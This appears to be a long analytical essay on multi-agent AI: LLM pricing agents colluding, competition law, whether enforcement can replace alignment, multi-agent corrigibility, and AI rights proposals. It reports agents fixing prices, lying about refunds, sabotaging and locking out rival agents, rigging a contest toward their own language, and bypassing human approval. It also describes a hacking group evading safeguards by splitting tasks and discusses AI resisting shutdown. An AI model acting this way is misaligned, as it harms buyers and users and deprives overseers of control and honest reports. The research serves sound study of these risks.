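Early experiments used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much long-run profit each action tends to bring. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two such programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the dispute that followed. Some economists argued that seemingly collusive prices can arise because the programs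 stop exploring before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model, by contrast, can set prices from a written instruction. In 2024, Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and their written plans often mentioned a fear of price wars. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

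There is also evidence from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. In a German study that Lee cites, petrol stations' profit margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

Language models can divide markets without discussing it. In another 2024 experiment that Lee describes, Ryan Lin and colleagues had two firms, run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents, sell two products over many rounds. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms chose quantities, not prices, and could not communicate. Each gradually withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply.

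A simple version shows why this pays. Suppose the price of each product is 20 minus the total number of units of it on sale. A makes drinks for 10 a unit and snacks for 12, while B makes drinks for 12 and snacks for 10. The table compares the competitive equilibrium, in which both firms sell both products, with a complete division.

| | Both sell both products | Each sells only its cheaper product |
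|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 6 | 5 |
| Price | 14 | 15 |
| Each firm's total profit | 20 | 25 |
| Concentration in each product market | 5,556 | 10,000 |

The last row uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A single seller scores 100², or 10,000. If a regulator counted drinks and snacks as one market, each firm would have half of it in both columns, so the index would be 5,000 either way and would not show the division.

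The division is also easy to sustain. B could gain only 2.25 by returning to drinks for one round, because drinks cost it more to make than they cost A, and A already supplies most buyers. If A responded by returning to snacks for good, B would lose 5 in every later round. Each firm therefore keeps to its own product if its δ is at least 0.31.

However, specialisation is not always collusive. If these firms competed on price, A would sell all the drinks anyway, because it could charge just under B's cost of 12. The harm comes when B's absence lets A charge more than that.

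### A private channel and a public board

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic ran Bertrand games with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, before any price war had started, one agent pointed out that a price war would cost everyone their margin and proposed dividing the market by coordinating "who covers which niches".

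Anthropic then removed every way for the agents to communicate directly. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report how far the prices were above cost or how many games it ran. The agreed price floors are therefore clearer evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

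Agents that think alike don't always cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward.

### Rival vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can. It buys stock, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices, and can also message or trade with its rivals. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, much as in the Bertrand model.

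Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all engaged in practices such as forming cartels, lying about refunds and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to some of this misconduct, including dishonesty. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no clear misconduct of this kind when it tested Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs its business without rival AI sellers.

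Cartels and threats persisted in Opus 4.8 after Anthropic dropped the training, although Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that they disappeared along with the lies. Andon Labs found that the model still fixed prices and divided markets, though less often than earlier models. In one run, it considered whether a proposal was collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, accepted and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against sellers that charged less than the agreed price. Andon Labs did not find the other deceptive or power-seeking conduct.

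The change also made Opus 4.8 worse at business. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging misconduct. The two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the training contributed.

A high price can be a mistake as well as a sign of collusion. Opus 4.8 charged well above its competitors' prices for Coke without being part of a cartel, and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped. It justified this in its notes as "premium positioning".

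The next model, Claude Fable 5, colluded more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. Despite this, Fable 5 finished behind both.

In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and each one was more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

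Recognising that price-fixing was wrong didn't always stop models from pursuing it. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Models in these tests often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs suggests this made misconduct easier to rationalise. The models might behave differently with real customers.

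Cartels in the Arena could also be short-lived. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15, waited for the others to agree and then charged $2.14. If customers always chose the cheapest machine, undercutting the others by one cent would have almost tripled Sol's profit until they responded.

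TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while its rivals GPT and Kimi broke two and one respectively. Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Distrust among sellers benefits buyers here because each broken truce brings a price cut.

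### Whether different sellers still collude

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that many of these experiments put identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real sellers differ in their models, instructions and information. They may also differ in patience, which largely determines whether tacit collusion can last.

Suppose A is patient (δ = 0.9) and B is impatient (δ = 0.3). If both charge 20 and split the customers equally, B will undercut. B would keep to 20 if it got at least 70% of the customers, and A would be patient enough to accept the other 30%. But charging the same price gives each of them half, so they would probably have to negotiate the unequal split. Differences in patience should therefore hinder silent price matching more than explicit agreement.

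Cost differences can also make collusion harder. If B's cost rises to 12 and A's stays at 10, A can still earn almost 200 a day during a price war by charging just under 12. The threat of a price war is then weaker, so A needs a δ of about 0.63 to keep its price at 20.

A third seller could also undermine the collusion by entering at 19.99 and taking every customer. If A and B persuaded it to charge 20 as well, A and B would each earn 333 instead of 500, and all three sellers would need a δ of about 2/3 to sustain that price.

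Lee tested differences between models, but not cost differences or new sellers entering the market. He used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Each saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, plus a short plan and lesson it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination.

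Each unit cost the seller 1. The products differed slightly, so a seller with a lower price gained customers without taking the whole market. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. In the table, 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the maximum joint profit. The figures cover the last 50 rounds, and each row averages 20 runs.

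| Sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
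| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits, but their prices were often high. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the most profitable level that many customers stopped buying, and those who still bought paid more than a successful cartel would have charged. The sellers' written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices.

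Gemini sellers sometimes made a similar mistake. They always opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs they stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Overall, markets with different models captured 31% of the possible gain and markets with one model captured 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model had prices closest to the competitive level, which supports the objection. Lee calls it significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, but the difference is not statistically significant after he corrects for comparing seven mixed markets. The apparent increase in collusion when Gemini sellers joined Claude or DeepSeek sellers is also not significant after this correction.

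In an experiment separate from their study of a shared energy reserve, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from using different models. Lee reports that they had two sellers compete by choosing quantities, and that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model. The Arena cartels also formed among different models, but those agents could message one another.

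Lee's results give another reason to doubt that silent collusion would last. After round 30, when a rival began charging at least a cent less, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. If three sellers held their prices at 2.05, the fourth could cut its price to 1.50 and raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, while the others' profits fell to 0.08 each. The agents might react more strongly to a cut that large, but if they didn't, a new seller willing to undercut them could break the arrangement.

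### What competition law prohibits

Competition law in the United States and the European Union focuses more on how sellers arrive at high prices than on the prices themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and American courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or divide markets as illegal without asking whether the agreements did harm.

The Supreme Court described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). It had earlier held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct alone doesn't prove an agreement.

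An agreement to fix prices is illegal even if software carries it out. In 2015, the Justice Department prosecuted David Topkins, who had conspired with other sellers to fix the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace and had written code to coordinate those prices.

Shared pricing software is a harder case, because the sellers may never contact one another. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data and received rent recommendations based partly on their competitors' data. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would restrict how RealPage's software uses such data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

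Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits collusive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. A firm may still respond independently to its rivals' observed prices.

Silence can count against a firm that has received a proposal to collude. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of an online booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The European Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had colluded if it knew of the message, unless it had, for example, publicly distanced itself from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability by blaming an algorithm, because the algorithm remains under its control.

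Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors over a private channel. If real companies' agents did the same, their messages would be strong evidence of collusion in either jurisdiction. Agents that only matched prices on a public board would be much harder to prosecute. The law also developed around human decisions, and Lee notes that scholars still debate who should be liable when no person intended to collude.

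An agent's notes may be poor evidence of collusion. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents used words such as "collude" and "collusion" in 34% of their decisions, more often than the other models did. Yet half of the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price, and the agents described even those prices as tacit collusion.

Punishing whichever seller raised prices first could also miss the seller that gained most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers opened at the highest price and tended to settle at the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more.

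## Whether enforcement can replace alignment

Competition law prohibits some of the ways sellers can harm their customers, but it doesn't require sellers to care about them. Operators could treat AI agents similarly, by controlling what agents can do to one another and ignoring what they want. If enforcement were good enough, alignment might not matter, where alignment is the degree to which an agent's aims and conduct match what its principal and the people affected want.

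Replacing alignment with enforcement is attractive because an operator can decide which files other companies' agents open and how many requests they send, even though it can't inspect the agents' aims. If agents A and B run on unconnected machines, A can't damage B's work, however much it would gain by doing so.

For enforcement to make the agents' goals irrelevant in general, three premises must be true:

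1. The rules cover every way in which agents can harm one another.
2. The enforcer is stronger than any agent or group of agents.
3. The rules serve principals and outsiders as well as the agents.

### Harms that the rules leave out

An operator can prevent harms it didn't foresee by listing the actions each agent may take and blocking everything else. An agent that can only read one folder and write to another can't delete a rival's database, even if nobody thought to prohibit that. For agents that share only a processor, such a list may be enough.

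Most useful agents share more than that, and they can do harm with actions that the operator has to permit. An agent that may edit shared code can break a function that others rely on. Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Anderson describes how a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards by dividing a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents. Checking combinations takes far more work than checking single actions. If 20 agents may each take ten different actions, the operator has 200 actions to review, but 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million sets of three.

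Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that when a contract can't cover every case, someone needs the authority to decide the ones it leaves out. One result is that the parties earn the most together when the productive asset belongs to whoever makes the more important decisions that the contract can't specify. For example, if two teams share a program, the best owner might be the team that has to maintain it.

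Rules for AI agents therefore need someone to decide the cases the rules don't cover. If a person decides, the agents have to be willing to stop and ask. If another AI agent decides, its own aims matter, so enforcement still depends on that agent being aligned.

### When agents outmatch the enforcer

An enforcer doesn't have to be more intelligent than the agents it controls. A password check is much simpler than the person trying to guess the password. Operating systems have long kept programs out of one another's memory, whatever the programs' authors wanted. The operator of a data centre also controls the machines and can switch them off.

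But this assumes the controls have no flaw an agent could find. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) asks why an AI system far more capable than its overseers would accept constraints. It might value accepting them, but then it would already be aligned in the way that matters. Its design might make the constraints impossible to get around, however capable it is, but nobody has shown how to build such a system. Or it might be unable to overcome them, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable.

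The paper also considers the more hopeful possibility that a capable system would accept correction because it concluded human trust was worth keeping. It warns that even human institutions designed this way have been fragile. Roman dictators and modern governments with emergency powers tended to extend their authority when the conditions restraining it weakened.

Agents that are individually weak can also overwhelm an enforcer by acting together. Suppose an agent gains 2 by breaking a rule, and the enforcer can investigate five violations an hour. A fine above 2 deters an agent acting alone, because the enforcer is certain to catch it. If 100 agents break the rule in the same hour, each has only a 5% chance of being fined, so the fine must exceed 40. Copies of one model are especially likely to break a rule at the same time because they tend to act alike.

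If something in a shared codebase leads an agent to misbehave, it may have the same effect on an AI monitor that runs on the same model. Anderson therefore recommends monitors that run on different models, ideally from a different family. Isolation doesn't always hold either. He reports that agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic have communicated in tests that were meant to keep them independent.

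### Whose interests the rules protect

An operator that depends on its customers has a reason to write rules that serve them, and governments can add rules to protect everyone else. For example, a cloud company could require agents to get their users' approval before spending more than a set amount, and competition law already protects buyers from cartels. So enforcement can, in principle, protect people who have no agent of their own.

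A rule can keep agents apart without anyone having decided whose wishes should prevail. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even a single agent usually has several principals, including its developer, the organisation that deploys it and its user, and that their interests may conflict. Deciding who takes precedence is a choice about values as well as a technical problem. When several agents have conflicting orders, somebody has to make that choice among all their principals.

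Agents can also obey every technical limit and still harm outsiders, for example by fixing prices. An operator that measured only crashes, idle time and complaints from agents would conclude that a market controlled by a cartel was working well.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested what agents do when their instructions conflict and nobody has resolved the conflict. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, but each was told to use a different programming language. The original was in Python and ran on a machine that all three could change. At first, no agent knew about the others. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

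On every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, defended their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Unsettled: the agents were still in conflict when time ran out.

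Most runs on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs on Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

Agents that end in a truce may have acted forcefully earlier. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout. The more capable models could take forceful action faster, and Anthropic concludes that an agent's ability to carry out tasks doesn't determine how well it coordinates.

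The rules didn't require an agent that had already won to let the others back in. The agents had the same task and access whichever model they ran on, so the difference between mostly failed runs and a 98% truce rate must come largely from the models. When the rules don't settle a conflict, the agents' dispositions matter a great deal.

Better access controls would have prevented most of the sabotage, but they wouldn't have settled which language to use. If the agents had taken turns, each could have spent its turn replacing the previous agent's work. If each had received its own copy of the backend, all three could have finished, but their principals would have had three versions to maintain and would still have had to choose one if customers needed a single service.

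In many of the successful truces, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't being hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in, which returned the decision to people who could change the instructions.

### A contest that favoured its author

In several runs on Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a tournament to compare how well the application performed in each language. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It wrote in a note that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and handed over the codebase, abandoning their users' instructions.

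The losing agents may still have had reason to agree to a biased contest. Suppose each user values a backend in their chosen language at 10 and gets nothing if another language wins or the conflict never ends. The table compares a fair contest with one that Rust wins 90% of the time.

| | Rust user's expected value | Go user's expected value | TypeScript user's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
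| Fair contest | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Contest that favours Rust | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an agent believes the only alternative is endless conflict, it should accept even a contest biased against it. Patient agents can sustain lopsided arrangements in repeated games for much the same reason.

The users, however, could have talked to one another, insisted on different criteria or changed their minds. The TypeScript user might have chosen that language because their staff knew how to maintain it, which a performance test doesn't measure. If that user finds out about the agreement and sends a new agent with the same order, the conflict starts again, because the new agent hasn't agreed to anything. The peace between the three agents therefore lasts only as long as their users don't interfere.

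It can still be right for an agent to give way. If none of the three agents had been willing to drop its instructions, they would have kept fighting. But an agent can stop work and report the conflict without giving another agent the right to decide it. Anthropic uses the tournament to illustrate a wider trade-off, in which agents that can resolve problems alone are more useful but may leave people with less control.

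The experiment can't show how often such conflicts would occur in practice, because Anthropic created this one deliberately and gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. Competing companies would rarely give their agents that much control over one machine, although teams within a company might. All three agents also ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand one another and agree. A Mythos 5 agent might be less successful at making peace with an agent that keeps escalating.

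### When corrigible agents form an incorrigible group

If the rules fail, an operator may still be able to stop or correct the agents. An agent's willingness to accept this is called corrigibility. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which would also follow an attacker's instructions.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if each agent is corrigible on its own, so an operator can't rely on testing each agent separately. In the paper's model, an agent can act at once, ask a person for approval or shut itself off. Asking is useful when the agent isn't sure whether the action would help or harm, because the person knows the answer. But people make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will act without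 asking.

In one example, agents A and B each control an advertising campaign for the same company. The marketing manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly. When deciding whether to run or scrap a campaign, the manager approves one that would earn 1 in 73% of cases and one that would lose 1 in 27% of cases.

Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, though it is uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40% of the budget and B's gets 60%, and the company earns the average of their values, weighted by budget share. For each combination, the table lists the result A expects, then the result B expects.

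| | B launches | B asks | B scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B scraps its campaign, A prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. The same is true of B if A scraps its campaign. Each agent is therefore corrigible when the operator tests it alone.

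Suppose both agents plan to ask for approval. A can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without it. If A does, B can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching without approval too. Going back to asking would then lower A's expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.18, so A has no reason to do it. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to bypass the manager, although both would expect higher payoffs if both asked.

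Each agent wants to avoid oversight only because it worries that the manager, if asked, might run just the other agent's campaign, and launching first removes that option.

### Why separate effects matter

A formula shows how the second agent changes the decision. Suppose an agent's beliefs about the value of an action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how prone the person is to mistakes. The agent will ask for approval if

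|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent is more willing to ask when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the person is more error-prone. In the advertising example, σ² and β are both 1, so an agent on its own asks as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Both agents meet this condition for their own campaigns, where μ is 0.48.

If B is going to launch anyway, A's decision only determines whether 40% of the budget moves from B's campaign to A's. The effect is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. A expects this to be worth 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for asking is then 0.16, well below 0.384.

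The result doesn't depend on the agents being so close to the limit of 0.5. By the same formula, both launching is an equilibrium whenever each agent expects its own campaign to earn some amount above 0.3 and the other's to lose that same amount. For some of those amounts, both asking is also an equilibrium, so the group's corrigibility depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

Agrawal and colleagues also identify a case in which corrigibility does carry over from single agents to groups. If the total value is the sum of the campaigns' values, B's campaign contributes the same amount whatever A does, so it doesn't affect A's choice. Agents that would ask when alone will then ask in a group of any size. This supports domain separation, because an operator could safely test agents one at a time if their effects were independent.

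Even a small interaction can make the result fail. Suppose running both campaigns earns an extra 0.15. If B is going to launch, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign expects launching to add 0.55. This is above the limit, so the agent stops asking. Putting agents in separate files or on separate machines is therefore not enough if the value of one agent's work depends on what another does.

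The model has only one human principal, and its agents choose simultaneously, with fixed beliefs and no communication. Communication might help the agents agree to wait, but one could also use it to mislead the other. Agrawal and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with several principals, who may disagree about whether an agent should stop.

Anderson argues that corrigibility, like many other properties, may not carry over from individual agents to groups. A group can also have abilities that none of its members has, and people may be unable to monitor it by reading each agent's activity separately. He cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Yet he found very few tests of groups in the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models.

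### Making peace pay for unaligned systems

Another approach is to accept that some AI systems will be unaligned and give them a reason to keep the peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AI systems with their own goals and roughly human-level abilities should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already do. The argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

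Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to retrain it or switch it off, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two players that can each attack the other or leave it alone.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for humans, 0 for AI systems |
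| Humans leave AI systems alone | 0 for humans, 5,000 for AI systems | 3,000 each |

This is a social dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

Threats of punishment don't help much, because a system that already expects humans to shut it down has little more to lose. A right not to be shut down could help, but only with some payoffs. Suppose attacking an unresisting opponent is worth 5,000, the system would get 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get 3,000 by leaving it alone. Humans could then keep 3,500 of the 5,000 and leave the system 1,500, and both would get more than those amounts. If attacking an unresisting opponent were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because giving the system 1,000 would leave humans 2,999. The system might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

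A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, since a successful attack could destroy the courts that would enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned 5,001, more than either could have gained by attacking.

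This comparison assumes that an attacker loses its earlier earnings and ends up with 5,000 in total. If it could keep those earnings, it would gain by attacking whenever it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades, however many it had already completed.

The calculation also ignores impatience. With enough impatience, no number of trades would be sufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number needed. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. Frequent trading makes the 0.9994 threshold easier to meet. With a thousand trades a day, an agent meets it by giving tomorrow more than about 55% as much weight as today.

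Even when trade is valuable enough, both sides attacking remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to fight than to be defeated. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest that legal rights could help by showing each side that the other intends to trade.

They also point to evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these people couldn't copy themselves or rapidly become much more capable than their trading partners, as an AI system might.

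### What humans would have to offer

Trade protects humans only while they have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to offer even if AI systems became better at every task. Suppose an AI system could do in one minute what takes a technician an hour, but could earn €100 in that minute by designing drugs instead. It would gain by paying the technician any amount under €100 to do the work.

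But if the system can cheaply run another copy of itself, it no longer has to choose between the two tasks. If the copy costs ten cents a minute, the system has no reason to pay the technician more than that. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would stop working if human labour lost its value to AI systems. They would deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves freely, and limit their privacy so that humans could judge how powerful they had become.

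Property could make AI systems more powerful. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If the AI side used its wealth to raise its chance of winning to 80%, it could expect 64% from fighting and would reject an equal split. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts could stop recognising an AI system's contracts and property if it used its resources to become more dangerous. The proposal still needs an external enforcer strong enough to detect and stop the build-up.

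In *AI rights for human safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett writes that he would extend these rights further than Salib and Goldstein would. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, another post there, suggests giving autonomy, including self-ownership, to AI systems that explicitly ask for it. It concedes that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

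*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a different reason for legal status. It treats personhood as a set of obligations that societies can adjust to solve particular problems. One such problem is that there is nobody to hold responsible if an AI agent without an owner causes harm. If the agent could own property and make contracts, it would have something to lose, much like an agent that has paid a deposit.

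*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a system has learned) and of the computing power they need to exist. It argues that a legal order based on these rights would protect AI systems from one another as well as from humans. Salib and Goldstein's model can't test this, because it treats all AI systems as one player. With many systems, those that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop an attacker, but a system with little to lose could still disrupt trade for everyone.

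*Against Coercion* leaves open which systems should qualify and how to count agents that can copy themselves. The answers would affect how much computing power is left for others. If every copy were entitled to the computing power it needed to exist, a system could increase its share by making more copies, just as a principal can get ten quotas by opening ten accounts.

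## How competition breaks arrangements

An arrangement that has held for years can fail without anyone changing its rules. Competition can break it in five ways:

1. A newcomer takes more than the others do.
2. The resource becomes too scarce to go round.
3. An agent expects to lose power and fights while it can still win.
4. Agents spend more and more on being first.
5. Principals replace agents that share with agents that win at others' expense.

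### A greedier sender

Computers that send data over the same internet link have to share its capacity, and in most networks no operator assigns the shares. The network forwards packets (small chunks of data) in the order they arrive and drops those it has no room for. Each sender therefore runs a congestion-control algorithm, which raises or lowers its sending rate in response to signs of overload, such as lost packets.

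Under the classic rule, a sender adds a little to its rate each round and halves it when the link overloads. Suppose A is sending 80 units and B 20 when they reach the link's capacity of 100. Both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, then add equal amounts until they fill the link again at 65 and 35. At the next overload, they are at 57.5 and 42.5. Each cut halves the gap between them, so they approach 50 each, although neither has any information about the other.

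Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain proved in 1989 that senders following this kind of rule end up with equal rates. According to *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, the proof assumes that both senders have the same delay and lose packets at the same moment. Even when those assumptions fail, the rule rarely shuts a sender out completely.

Now suppose A cuts its rate by only a tenth. The shares settle near 83 and 17, where A and B each give up 8.3 units at an overload and then win the same amount back. If B adopts A's rule, the shares return to 50 each, but the link overloads five times as often, because the senders free up only 10 units each time instead of 50. (They also keep the link fuller on average, so whether they are worse off depends on how much the lost packets cost them.)

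In this model, a sender that cuts its rate by a tenth gets five times as much capacity as one that halves its rate. This ratio stays the same however many senders there are of each kind, so every sender that still halves its rate has a reason to switch.

A service can also gain an advantage by opening several connections. If each connection gets an equal share, a service with four connections gets 80% of the link when its rival has one. The file-sharing service Mega left competing services a small fraction of their fair share, and Philip and colleagues partly attribute this to its use of multiple connections.

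### BBR against CUBIC

CUBIC, the most common congestion-control algorithm among popular websites, cuts the amount of data it has in transit by 30% when it loses a packet. CUBIC's main rival, BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, sets its sending rate from estimates of the link's capacity and the travel time. The first version of BBR largely ignored lost packets.

In an early test that Philip and colleagues describe, one BBR connection took 40% of a link and left 60% to one CUBIC connection. When the BBR connection competed with 16 CUBIC connections, it still took 40%. Each CUBIC connection got less than 4%, when an equal share would have been about 6%.

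Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, ran the first version of BBR on a link with ten connections. BBR connections took more than their share, especially when they were in the minority. With one to five BBR connections, the shares also swung back and forth instead of settling.

The swings come from a measurement that BBR makes every ten seconds. BBR almost stops sending for a fifth of a second so that the queue at the link can empty and it can measure the travel time without any waiting. CUBIC keeps sending, and if it has many packets in the queue, BBR counts part of the waiting time as travel time (in one run, its estimate was 34% too high) and keeps too much data in transit for the next ten seconds. This crowds CUBIC out, so the queue is empty at BBR's next pause. BBR then measures correctly and slows down,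 CUBIC recovers, and the cycle starts again.

Google has since revised BBR twice and was using the third version on all its sites by 2025. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the revisions helped. Its harm score is 0 if CUBIC loses only as much bandwidth as it would under equal sharing, and rises as CUBIC loses more. On a slow link where one BBR connection competed with five CUBIC connections, the score fell from 0.68 with the first version to 0.09 with the third.

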